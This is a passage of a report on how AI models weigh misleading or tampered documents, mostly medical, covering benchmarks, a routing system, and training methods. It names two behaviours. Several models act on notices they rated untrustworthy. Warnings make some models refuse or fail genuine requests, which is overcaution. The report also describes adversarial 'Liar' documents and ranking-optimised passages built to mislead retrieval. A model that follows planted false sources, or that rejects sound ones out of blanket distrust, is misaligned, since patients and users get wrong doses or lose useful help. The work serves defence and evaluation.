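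GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.0% of the time. When it favors the outdated advice, it might well treat a sound, up-to-date protocol as suspect. GPT-4o chose the outdated advice only 7.6% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. Both models are old by late 2026, and their successors probably know more of the recent guidance.

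The models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at their training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidance appears in fewer texts than older guidance. If so, an assistant can't safely assume it knows everything published before its cutoff. It should be more confident about a dose that textbooks have repeated for 20 years, such as enoxaparin's, than about a recommendation that changed six months before the cutoff.

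Models were much worse at recalling what earlier guidelines had recommended, with accuracy only 25% to 54% of that for current advice. The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year in fewer than 4% of cases. So when a protocol conflicts with a model's memory, the model cannot reliably distinguish an outdated protocol from one that was never correct.

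Looking things up did not always improve accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy on current advice rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of search tools but fell to 76.6% with another. The largest gain, 14 points, was on past guidance. In one failure the researchers examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search had also returned documents that contradicted it. Contradictory abstracts had a similar effect in the study by Javadi and colleagues.

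Checking a source helps only if the model acts on the result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, in subjects such as arithmetic, logic and genetics. They asked models to judge a proposed answer, and separately gave them the same answer as outside evidence while they worked on the problem. On one group of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them.

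Models also accepted a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined to give it. This makes a model's memory less useful as a check, because the model is least likely to catch errors it would have made itself. Kawada and Kellis give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If a calculator returns 137, a quick check of the last digit won't reveal the error. The false enoxaparin protocol passes a similar check, because 1.5 mg/kg is a real dose. The software should run the check as a separate step and use the result to decide which answer to give. Otherwise, the model may find the error and still repeat it.

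### Adding a sound document

One way to counter a false document is to give the model a true one as well. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, using 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. They used web pages that human assessors had labeled helpful or harmful, along with false documents written by language models. The most damaging kind, which they call "Liar" documents, were written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer instead of being rewritten from an existing page.

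The table shows how often GPT-4.1 reached the right conclusion on the 27 general questions. In all these cases, the user's wording already leaned toward the right answer.

| Documents supplied | Right conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% |
| One Liar document | 1.7% |
| One helpful and one Liar document | 39.1% to 45.0% |
| Eight Liar passages and two helpful ones | 4.35% |
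| Eight helpful passages and two false ones | At or near 100% |

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence in the same pool can preserve accuracy, which is true when most of the pool is helpful. A single helpful document beside a Liar document preserved much less accuracy, and GPT-4.1 would have answered correctly about twice as often if it had read neither. This result looks worse than MedMisBench's, where strong models kept most of their correct answers when true and false claims appeared together. Perhaps the difference arises because a whole article is more persuasive than a sentence.

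Putting the helpful document first or second made little difference. Order mattered far more in the test by Gorenshtein and colleagues, but their two guideline excerpts differed by only about a line, while the documents here reached opposite conclusions.

Adding more documents does not reliably protect against a determined attacker, who can add more too. When ordinary ranking software chose ten passages from the whole collection, more than nine of the ten were typically adversarial, because their makers had designed them to rank highly. GPT-4.1 then answered neutrally worded questions correctly 24.9% of the time on COVID-19 and 13.0% of the time on the other treatments.

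Models consistently resisted false documents better when the topic was COVID-19. After one Liar document and a neutral question, GPT-5 was right 31.1% of the time on COVID-19 but only 2.6% on other treatments. The researchers suspect that developers trained models especially hard against pandemic myths. If they are right, a model's memory is a better check on famous falsehoods than on obscure ones, and it is probably least useful for checking a hospital's local protocol.

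These percentages come from 49 questions, and another language model judged which side each answer took. They are too rough to predict how often a hospital's assistant would fail, but the gap between 92.5% and 45% is large. In the enoxaparin question, the assistant has one false protocol and one genuine label, which is closest to the case of one false and one helpful document. The assistant needs a way to decide which to believe, or whether to set both aside.

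### Choosing between five answers

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) describes a system, Med-TrustRouter, that makes this choice for each question by routing it to one of several ways of answering.

The researchers first built a benchmark of false medical material. For each of a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, a language model wrote either a misleading passage or a flawed chain of reasoning that supported a particular wrong answer. A passage might present outdated guidance as current, reverse a contraindication, point toward a disease that resembles the right one, or selectively support a wrong option. Flaws in the reasoning could include settling on a diagnosis too early or abandoning a correct answer after too much checking. The researchers kept an item only if at least two of three AI judges rated the error as subtle.

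The accuracy of models that simply used the false passages fell from 85.7% to 33.3%. False reasoning lowered accuracy less, from 86.2% to 59.1%. A medically trained reviewer examined 196 of the items and found 93.9% at least partly plausible, subtle and misleading. Only a third met the strictest standard on all three counts, and 13 supported the right answer.

For each question, the system collects five answers:

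- **Direct:** the model answers from the question alone.
- **Retrieval:** it answers with the passage in front of it, after a warning that the passage may be outdated or unsafe.
- **Reflection:** it reviews a supplied chain of reasoning and then answers.
- **Verification:** a model from a different family judges the direct answer, again from the question alone.
- **Reconciliation:** the model writes down what it remembers, compares this with the passage, discards whatever seems unreliable and answers.

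The system produces the direct and verified answers without the passage, so a false passage can't influence them. They are the closest the system has to independent checks, although both still depend on what language models learned in training.

A separate model, the evidence judge, also reads the passage and rates it as trustworthy, untrustworthy or uncertain. The router combines these ratings with other signals, such as which answers agree. From past questions with known answers, it has learned to estimate how likely each of the five is to be right. It makes each estimate 30 times, using slightly different samples of the past questions, and treats the spread of the results as its uncertainty. Each answer then gets a score:

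score = estimated gain over the direct answer − 0.25 × uncertainty

The router keeps the direct answer unless another one is confidently better. The best alternative must beat the direct answer's score by at least 0.02, and its uncertainty must not exceed 0.30. (It must also score at least −0.05, which rarely matters.)

Suppose the router estimates that the direct answer has a 70% chance of being right, with an uncertainty of 0.04. Its gain over itself is zero, so it scores 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. If reconciliation has a 78% chance and an uncertainty of 0.08, it scores 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, and the router switches to it. If reconciliation has only a 71% chance and an uncertainty of 0.04, it scores 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.00. The router then keeps the direct answer because reconciliation's score is only 0.01 higher.

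The one exception is when the judge marks the passage as trustworthy. The router then skips the safety test and must choose between the retrieval and reflection answers, which rely most on outside material. Without this rule, it would keep too many direct answers to questions that a model can't answer from memory. For example, PubMedQA, one of the three clean exams in the evaluation, asks about the findings of particular studies. On that exam, the direct answer was right on 48.1% of questions and the retrieval answer on 69.7%.

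### How well the router works

In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 2,377 questions in seven settings. Three settings were ordinary exams, and the other four combined standard or harder questions with false passages or false reasoning. The table shows each method's average over the seven settings and its worst result in any single setting.

| Method | Average | Worst setting | Where it did worst |
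|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.0% | 48.1% | PubMedQA |
| Retrieval | 56.4% | 21.7% | False reasoning, harder questions |
| Verification | 73.5% | 46.9% | PubMedQA |
| Astute RAG | 76.3% | 54.8% | PubMedQA |
| FaithfulRAG | 75.6% | 56.7% | False reasoning, harder questions |
| InstructRAG | 78.0% | 54.6% | False reasoning, harder questions |
| Gated Verify | 76.1% | 61.9% | False reasoning, harder questions |
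| Med-TrustRouter | 78.9% | 69.2% | False passages, harder questions |

Each fixed method failed somewhere because it handled every question the same way. Direct answers and verification ignore the passage, so a false passage can't mislead them, but they also can't use the answer when the passage contains it. Retrieval can use that answer but can also be misled by a false passage. Astute RAG, an earlier method that compares passages with the model's memory, did very well on the standard questions with false passages, at 91.1%, but apparently overrode genuine studies too readily on PubMedQA. InstructRAG, which has the model write out a rationale for how it uses its documents, did well on PubMedQA but was often misled by false reasoning on the harder questions.

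The router's average was only about one percentage point above InstructRAG's, a difference Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is within noise. InstructRAG scored higher in five of the seven settings. The router made up the difference mainly on the harder questions with false reasoning, where it scored 71.1% to InstructRAG's 54.6%, but that setting has only 97 test questions. The router's better worst-case result is less likely to be due to chance and probably matters more to a hospital, which can't know in advance what kind of false document it will encounter. Still, Gated Verify, a simple fixed rule, came closer to the router's worst-case result than the better-known methods did, at 61.9%.

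Taking a vote among the same five answers worked less well, with an average accuracy of 75.8% and a worst result of 59.8%. Several of the answers may rest on the same false passage, so a simple vote can count that passage more than once. At least one of the five answers was right 90.9% of the time on average, so a better way of choosing among them could still improve accuracy considerably.

The rule that favors direct answers doesn't prevent all harm. With false material present, the router's correct-to-wrong rate was 4.0% and 5.7% on the two sets of standard questions, and 12.9% and 10.6% on the harder ones. On the standard questions with false passages, the router changed 32 answers from right to wrong, but it also changed 48 from wrong to right.

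An attacker would probably target the exception for trusted passages, because a false passage that the judge marks as trustworthy gets past the safety test. The exception still helps, since removing it lowered the worst result from 68.2% to 63.9% in one run. The researchers argue that if the judge fails to recognize a new kind of attack, the system falls back toward the direct answer. That is true when the judge is unsure, but not when it wrongly marks the passage as trustworthy. The exception applied to about 370 test questions, and the published percentages imply that only 241 of them came from PubMedQA. Some of the others probably involved false material that the judge had marked as trustworthy.

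Cost is a smaller problem. The router needs about 5.8 model calls per question, and the researchers estimate that it costs $6.94 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.87 for direct answers. Less than a cent per question is easily worth paying when a wrong dose could cause a bleed, though the extra calls may make a clinician wait longer.

A system like this could do well on the enoxaparin protocol, because the direct answer would probably be close to the label's dose and the judge would have good reason to reject 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours. It would not help with the deleted allergy. All five answers could be amoxicillin, including the direct answer, because the model would have no information about the allergy. The router would need a sixth option of withholding the recommendation until someone has asked the woman about her allergies.

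## Measuring suspicion without rewarding blanket distrust

A hospital might look for an assistant that resists the false enoxaparin protocol by testing several products on false protocols and buying the one that repeats the fewest errors. That product could easily be one that ignores all protocols, including correct ones.

### Why false documents alone make a bad test

Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 medical questions, and each gets 80 right without any documents. One ignores any documents the software retrieves, so it always gets the same 80 right. The other reads them, and gets 95 right when they are sound and 76 when they are misleading.

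| Assistant | No documents | Sound documents | Misleading documents | 1% of documents misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores documents | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reads documents | 80 | 95 | 76 | 94.8 |

If the hospital tests only with misleading documents, the assistant that ignores them scores higher, with 80 right answers to the other's 76. Its correct-to-wrong rate is 0%, while the other assistant's is at least 5%, because at least 4 of its 80 initially right answers become wrong.

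Most hospital documents are sound, though. If 1% are misleading, the assistant that reads them averages 94.8 right answers (0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 76). Ignoring documents would give more right answers only if more than 79% of them were misleading.

Counting right answers treats every error as equally bad. In this example, the assistant that reads documents makes about 5.2 errors per 100 questions, and only 0.24 of those involve a misleading document. The assistant that ignores documents makes 20. Ignoring documents would be the safer policy only if an error with a misleading document were more than about 63 times as harmful as any other error. That could be true of a question about an anticoagulant dose, but it is unlikely for most questions.

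Testing with only false documents is still useful because the correct-to-wrong rate estimates the risk to a patient whose protocol has been altered. An intruder chooses which protocols to alter, so an average of 1% is a poor guide to that patient's risk.

In their main MedMisBench runs, Zhou and colleagues added only false claims, so a model that ignored every added claim would have had the best possible score. Their runs with all the claims together are fairer because they include a true claim that a good model can use.

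### One question in four versions

The MIST benchmark, from August 2026, avoids one-sided testing by presenting each of its 1,000 questions alone, with misleading text, with correct text and with irrelevant text. The question and its possible answers stay the same, so any consistent change in accuracy comes from the added text.

The added correct text has the same style and kind of source as the misleading text and sounds about as confident. The added irrelevant text is of similar length. If the false claims had all come from forums and the true ones from textbooks, a model could have done well by looking only at the source.

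MIST's questions cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, consumer finance and workplace rules, so it is not a medical test. The researchers adapted 800 of the questions from existing tests and had annotators write the other 200. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one, so no grader's opinion affects the score.

The table gives *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*'s results for seven leading models as their developers released them.

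| Model | No added text | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Correct-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 76.6% | 97.4% | 92.8% | 19.2% |
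| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 39.7% |

Irrelevant text changed these models' accuracy by one percentage point at most, so the drop came from the misleading content rather than the extra length. Across all 23 models in the study, misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were almost equally accurate without added text, so an ordinary exam would not have shown a difference between them, but misleading text made Opus 4.7 lose about twice as many of its correct answers as Opus 4.8.

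GPT-5.5's correct-to-wrong rate varied widely with the kind of source. It was 25.5% when the misleading text looked like a retrieved document, 18.3% for an answer key, 2.6% for a forum post and zero for a user's own belief. Each kind of source was tested on a different set of roughly 110 questions, so the exact order is uncertain. But a hospital assistant gets most of its information from retrieved documents, which had the highest rate.

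MIST's overall score, the average of the four accuracies, still favors blanket distrust. If GPT-5.5 had ignored all the added text, it would have scored about 96.0% in every version, higher than the 94.2% it actually averaged. It answered almost all the questions correctly without added text, so correct text could raise its accuracy by at most 4 points, while misleading text could lower it far more. Correct text raised it by 2.5 points, and misleading text lowered it by 9.9.

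Those two figures imply that GPT-5.5 does better by reading documents than by ignoring them if fewer than about 20% of those that contain an answer are misleading. For Claude Opus 4.7, the limit is about 8%. Both limits are far above any plausible rate of tampering in a hospital, so the models are right to read the documents. The four accuracies are informative if a hospital looks at them separately and weights them by how often each kind of document occurs, but their plain average is not. A medical test would also need many questions that a model can't answer without the document.

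### Matched tests with medical questions

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for 81 yes-or-no questions about treatments, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. It included 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers, with an average length of 2,347 words. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time with no document, 97.5% with the correct one and 64.5% with the incorrect one. With both, it was right 94.5% of the time when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second.

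Blanket distrust would be obvious on this test, because a version of GPT-4o that ignored the documents would score 20 points lower when the document was correct. Ignoring the documents would raise its overall score only if more than about 61% of them were wrong.

The prompts told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated an incorrect document may have been following instructions. The right answer was also "no" in 73.5% of cases. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 73.5% in every condition and beaten GPT-4o on the incorrect documents. A better test would balance the right answers and allow the model to disagree with its source.

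Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested true sentences on their MedMisBench questions. Given a true sentence, all three of their models chose the right option more than 88% of the time, including a small model that scored only 47% without one. So researchers can build a large matched medical test with questions hard enough for a model to benefit from reading. But a high score with true text doesn't prove that a model weighed the evidence. The same small model chose the false option 63% of the time after false evidence, so it probably followed much of what it read.

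### Sound updates that only partly get through

Blanket distrust would be especially harmful when medicine has changed and a document correctly contradicts the model's outdated memory. Current models already lose parts of such updates, even though no one trained them to be suspicious.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 changes to individual recommendations between successive versions of real guidelines. Of these, 152 change a dose or schedule. The researchers gave 14 models the old recommendation and a passage from the new guideline, both labeled with their years, and asked them to update the recommendation.

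GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct under the new guidance, and applied every clinically important part of the change. Suppose a new guideline recommends enoxaparin once a day for patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. The answer "give enoxaparin once a day" recognizes the change but omits the condition, and following it would halve the daily dose for patients with healthy kidneys.

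| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, recognized nearly every revision but fully applied only about three-quarters of them. The evidence points to incomplete use of the new guidelines rather than distrust of them. The researchers had told the models to update the old advice from the new passage, so the models had no particular reason to doubt it.

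A model that distrusted the passage would also tend to keep the old advice. Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, wrongly kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. It commonly left out a detail or a condition, got the strength of a recommendation wrong, or applied only part of the change. It was also less likely to apply long recommendations in full, as one would expect if it was losing details while summarizing.

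Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old. Outdated content fell to 4.3% of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share of changes the model fully applied rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. If distrust had caused most of the gap, this instruction should have helped more. Distrust may still explain some of the failures, since the researchers could see only the answers and not their causes.

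Incomplete answers can still be dangerous. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers and found that 144 did not fully apply the change, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. The researchers had included extra cases of some kinds of revision, so these proportions don't represent guidelines in general.

ChronoEvo provides a baseline for measuring the effect of added suspicion. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5.6 Sol fully applied 77.9% of revisions. If a developer makes the model more suspicious and that share falls to 70%, the added suspicion accounts for about 8 points of the 30-point shortfall. Without the baseline, someone might attribute the whole shortfall to suspicion.

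### How trust changes with stated reliability

A well-calibrated assistant should rely less on a source as the source becomes less reliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, do this. The title comes from the paper's other experiments, which attributed hints to a professor, a friend or a dog.

The models answered general-knowledge questions with four options. The prompt described a predictor that was right a stated percentage of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It then named the predictor's choice, for example D. Only the stated accuracy varied, from 0% to 100%.

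Probability theory says how much the hint should count. If the predictor's accuracy is r and D is right, the predictor names D with probability r. If another option is right, it names D with probability (1 − r) ÷ 3. The likelihood ratio is therefore

3r ÷ (1 − r)

and the model should multiply its odds on D by this number. At an accuracy of 25%, the ratio is 1 and the hint should change nothing, because a predictor that is right a quarter of the time is only guessing. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against D.

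The table converts the average changes in the models' odds into the same kind of multiplier.

| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

When the predictor was always wrong, Gemma should have ruled out the predictor's choice, D. Instead, it chose D 73.2% of the time, up from 49.2% without a hint. Qwen's response to a 95% accurate source was almost exactly right, so a test with only reliable sources would have made it look well calibrated. As the source's accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct multiplier grows 361-fold, but Qwen's grew about 4-fold and Gemma's only 1.5-fold.

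Both models could move away from an option when the wording was direct. They chose D less often when told that a professor thought the answer was "not" D. But when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", both still moved slightly toward the suggested option on average. In another test, Guo and colleagues put a professor's hint inside a retrieved web page and warned the model not to rely on it. Qwen's multiplier fell from about 39 to 5.6, a large drop, but the hint still had considerable influence.

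Much larger models may do better, and a hint in an exam differs from a hospital protocol, but the method would carry over well. A hospital could tell an assistant that pharmacists had found errors in 1 in 1,000 of a folder's doses, then repeat the test with 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. An assistant that trusts everything or ignores everything would respond the same way each time. A calibrated assistant would ask for more checks as the error rate rose.

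### Ratings and actions

An assistant can rate a source as untrustworthy and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 196 false notices about passwords, payments and schedules with a genuine notice from the same invented organization. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on the notice and simulated tools for doing so. When models had rated a false notice 3 or lower, they still carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

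Asking for the rating changed what the models did. When the researchers did not ask for it, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. A test that began by asking a medical AI "Do you trust this protocol?" could therefore make it look safer than it would be on a ward, where nobody would ask it that question.

Kanaan and colleagues tested a simple defense, a warning about misinformation, on both false and genuine notices. The warning cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests the model carried out correctly from 89% to 48%. With only false notices, they would have seen the improvement but not this drop.

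If 1% of notices are false, the warning would prevent about 0.2 harmful actions and block about 41 useful ones per 100 notices. A harmful action would have to be about 185 times as bad as a missed useful one for the warning to be worthwhile. A large payment to a thief might be that much worse, but a false change of meeting room would not be.

### A proposal for a medical test

A medical test could combine the best features of these studies. The design that follows is a proposal, not an existing benchmark.

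Each case would come with several versions of one document. For the enoxaparin question, they might look like this:

| Version | Content | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | The label's regimens, with the reduced dose for poor kidney function | Gives the reduced dose and raises no alarm about the protocol |
| Altered | 1.5 mg/kg every 8 hours | Flags the dose and doesn't recommend it |
| Outdated | 1 mg/kg every 12 hours for everyone | Points out that the reduced dose is missing |
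| Genuinely revised | A real change from after the model's training | Applies the whole change |

The test needs a real guideline revision, because an assistant would be right to reject an invented one. Enoxaparin may have no suitable revision, so the test's builders would need to use guidelines that changed recently. They could ask about both the changed and unchanged passages. They should also include versions of the question with no document and with an irrelevant one, as in MIST.

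Tampered doses and legitimately revised doses should look equally surprising. If only the tampered ones look strange, an assistant can pass by rejecting anything strange. When both look equally surprising, the assistant needs some way to tell them apart, such as a search tool that finds the current label or an official notice. In some cases, the test builders should remove that evidence too, so that no assistant could know which version it has and the right response is to ask for a check.

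Altered patient records also need accurate counterparts. One chart might contain the mistaken weight of 143 kg, with last week's scale reading of 65 kg still in the notes. Its counterpart would belong to a patient who really weighs 143 kg. Another chart might be missing a penicillin allergy that an old letter describes, while in its counterpart an allergist removed the allergy after testing. An assistant that flagged every high weight or missing allergy would do well on the altered charts and badly on the accurate ones. Some altered charts should contain no trace of the deleted allergy, to test whether the assistant suggests asking the patient about allergies before a first dose.

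Realistic rates of tampering are hard to test directly because, at 1 in 1,000, the builders would need 100,000 documents to include 100 altered ones. They could instead test a few hundred sound versions and a few hundred altered ones, each in a fresh conversation, and weight the results by how common each kind is in hospitals. Measuring false alarms takes a larger sample, because showing that they occur less than once in 1,000 sound documents requires about 3,000 sound documents with no false alarms. A few long sessions in which almost all the documents are sound would show whether the assistant behaves differently when problems are rare.

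The assistant should answer in free text, as it would for a doctor. Graders would record the treatment it recommended, whether it flagged the right claim in the right document, whether it raised a false alarm, and whether it applied a genuine revision in full. They would then weight each error by its likely harm.

With the decision rule's invented values, following a corrupted source costs 100 units, ignoring a sound one costs 5, and a perfect check costs 1. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are corrupted:

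| Assistant | Corrupted documents it avoids following | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every document | 0% | 10,000 |
| Ignores every document | 100% | 49,500 |
| Flags every document for a check | 100% | 10,000 |
| Flags 80% of corrupted documents and 5% of sound ones | 80% | 2,575 |

The selective assistant does the least harm, although it misses a fifth of the corrupted documents. Its advantage depends on how rarely it raises false alarms. If only 10 of the 10,000 documents were corrupted, its total would be about 708, compared with 1,000 for the assistant that follows everything. If it also flagged 10% of sound documents instead of 5%, its total would rise to 1,207, and the hospital would be better off with the assistant that follows everything.

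Thousands of free-text answers are too many for clinicians to grade alone. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests automatic graders on records of clinical tasks with planted faults. A majority vote of language models caught 87% of the faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The original grader caught 91% but accepted all 38 records in which the researchers had left out a laboratory check.

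The graders should therefore see which documents and results the assistant opened, as well as its answer. An assistant that recommends the right enoxaparin dose without looking up the patient's creatinine is right by luck, and it may give the next patient the wrong dose. Clinicians would still have to set the harm weights and review a sample of the grades. In the ChronoEvo study, GPT-5 judged that 57.3% of the 300 reviewed answers fully applied the revision, while the physicians judged that 52.0% did.

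The builders would also have to keep the altered documents private and replace the genuine revisions regularly. A revision that is new to one year's models may be in the next year's training data, and a model could then answer correctly without trusting the document.

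## Training a model to trust selectively

A developer whose model does badly on a matched test can change the software around it, as Zhang and colleagues did with a router that leaves the answering model unchanged. The developer can also reword the model's instructions or train the model.

### A written warning

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the sources may be wrong. A hospital can do this in a minute without the developer's help.

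Omar, Sorin and colleagues, who later planted false advice in discharge notes, ran an early medical test in *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025). They gave six models 300 fictional cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or medical condition. On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of their answers. A prompt written to discourage this cut the average to 44%, and cut the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Those models are now old, and because every case contained an invented detail, the study couldn't show whether the prompt also made models doubt real tests they didn't know.

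*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), which reports the MedMisBench results, provides some evidence of such a drawback. On 600 questions, a warning cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct-to-wrong rate from 62.3% to 48.3%, but the model's accuracy on questions with no added text fell from 85.3% to 81.5%. Those questions contained nothing false, so the model may have started to doubt the facts of the case itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on them fell by less than a point. When the models received true and false claims together, the warning raised both models' accuracy by about 4 points, so it didn't simply make them ignore all the claims.

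*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-sentence warning with both true and false information. Three copies of a model discussed a question about common sense, general knowledge or ethics, and then voted. When all three had read the same false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and subject, by up to 18 percentage points. When they had read a true passage or none, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Adding another copy of the model to list unsupported claims before the vote never helped and required more computation.

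Becker and colleagues conclude that a developer can use the warning without knowing whether the sources are reliable. That is too optimistic for a hospital, where false documents are rare. If 1% of documents are false, an 18-point gain on those adds only 0.18 points overall, and a loss of 0.2 points on the rest would cancel it. A study with fewer than 200 questions per subject can't detect a loss that small. Losses can also be much larger. In the study by Kanaan and colleagues, a warning roughly halved the share of genuine requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out.

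### The same question in four contexts

Training could in principle do better than a warning, because a developer can show the model sound sources as well as false ones. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* describes a method for this called SCOPE, which uses the same four contexts as the MIST benchmark (no added text, misleading, correct and irrelevant). It works in four steps:

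1. The researchers collect 5,000 questions, none of them in MIST, and write all four versions of each.
2. They run the model on the versions with no added text and with misleading text, looking for questions that it gets right alone and wrong after the misleading text.
3. For each of these, they save the model's right response and its wrong one, with the reasoning in full.
4. They train the model to prefer the right response to the wrong one in all four contexts, giving each context equal weight.

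When the model had no usable right response of its own, the researchers gave it a private note to help it produce one, and threw out any response that mentioned the note. These notes helped produce 82 of the 1,393 right responses for Qwen3-4B, but 887 of the 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The training itself uses a standard technique, direct preference optimization. For each response, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

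s = β × log(probability of the response now ÷ its probability in the original model)

Here β is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.1. The next step subtracts the wrong response's score from the right one's:

Δ = s(right) − s(wrong)

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the average over the saved pairs of

−log(1 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ))

Before training, the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the right response more likely and the wrong one less likely until Δ reaches 2, the loss falls to 0.13. SCOPE calculates this separately for each context and averages the four:

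total loss = ¼ × (loss with no added text + misleading + correct + irrelevant)

The researchers compared SCOPE with a written warning, with training on misleading cases alone, and with training the model only to imitate the right responses in all four contexts.

| Model and treatment | No added text | Misleading | Correct | Correct-to-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untouched | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
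| Qwen3-4B, warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading cases only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untouched | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, warning | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 20.4% |
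| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading cases only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

Training Llama only on misleading cases apparently taught it to reject added text, whether true or false. When the added text supported the correct answer, the model was right only 56.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% when it had no added text. A model that ignored its sources would have scored the same in both conditions. SCOPE raised accuracy with supporting text to 80.0%, slightly above the original model's score.

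SCOPE's resistance to misleading text is less remarkable. On Qwen3-4B, a plain warning came within two points of SCOPE's correct-to-wrong rate, a gap that could be chance. SCOPE's clearer advantage is that it preserves the model's accuracy when the documents are correct. Suppose 1% of the documents bearing on an answer are misleading and the rest are correct. Based on the table, the untouched Qwen3-4B would be right 97.7% of the time, the version with the warning 96.3%, and the SCOPE version 97.9%. The warning would do more harm than good unless an error caused by a misleading document were about nine times as bad as any other error. An error about an anticoagulant dose could easily be that much worse, but with SCOPE the hospital wouldn't have to give up overall accuracy to guard against it.

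However, the training doesn't reward a model for learning something new from a document. In all four contexts, it favors the same right response, usually one that the model wrote without any added text, so a model that ignored every document would satisfy all four preferences. The trained models did still use what they read, since Llama's accuracy was 8 points higher with correct text than without it.

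After SCOPE, false retrieved documents still turned 24.7% of Qwen3-4B's right answers wrong, down from 52.0%, and 29.9% of Llama's, down from 45.1%. The researchers trained only these two small models, once each, on non-medical questions. Larger models may respond differently, and even without SCOPE, GPT-5.5 had a lower overall correct-to-wrong rate than either small model had with it.

### Swapping the reliability labels

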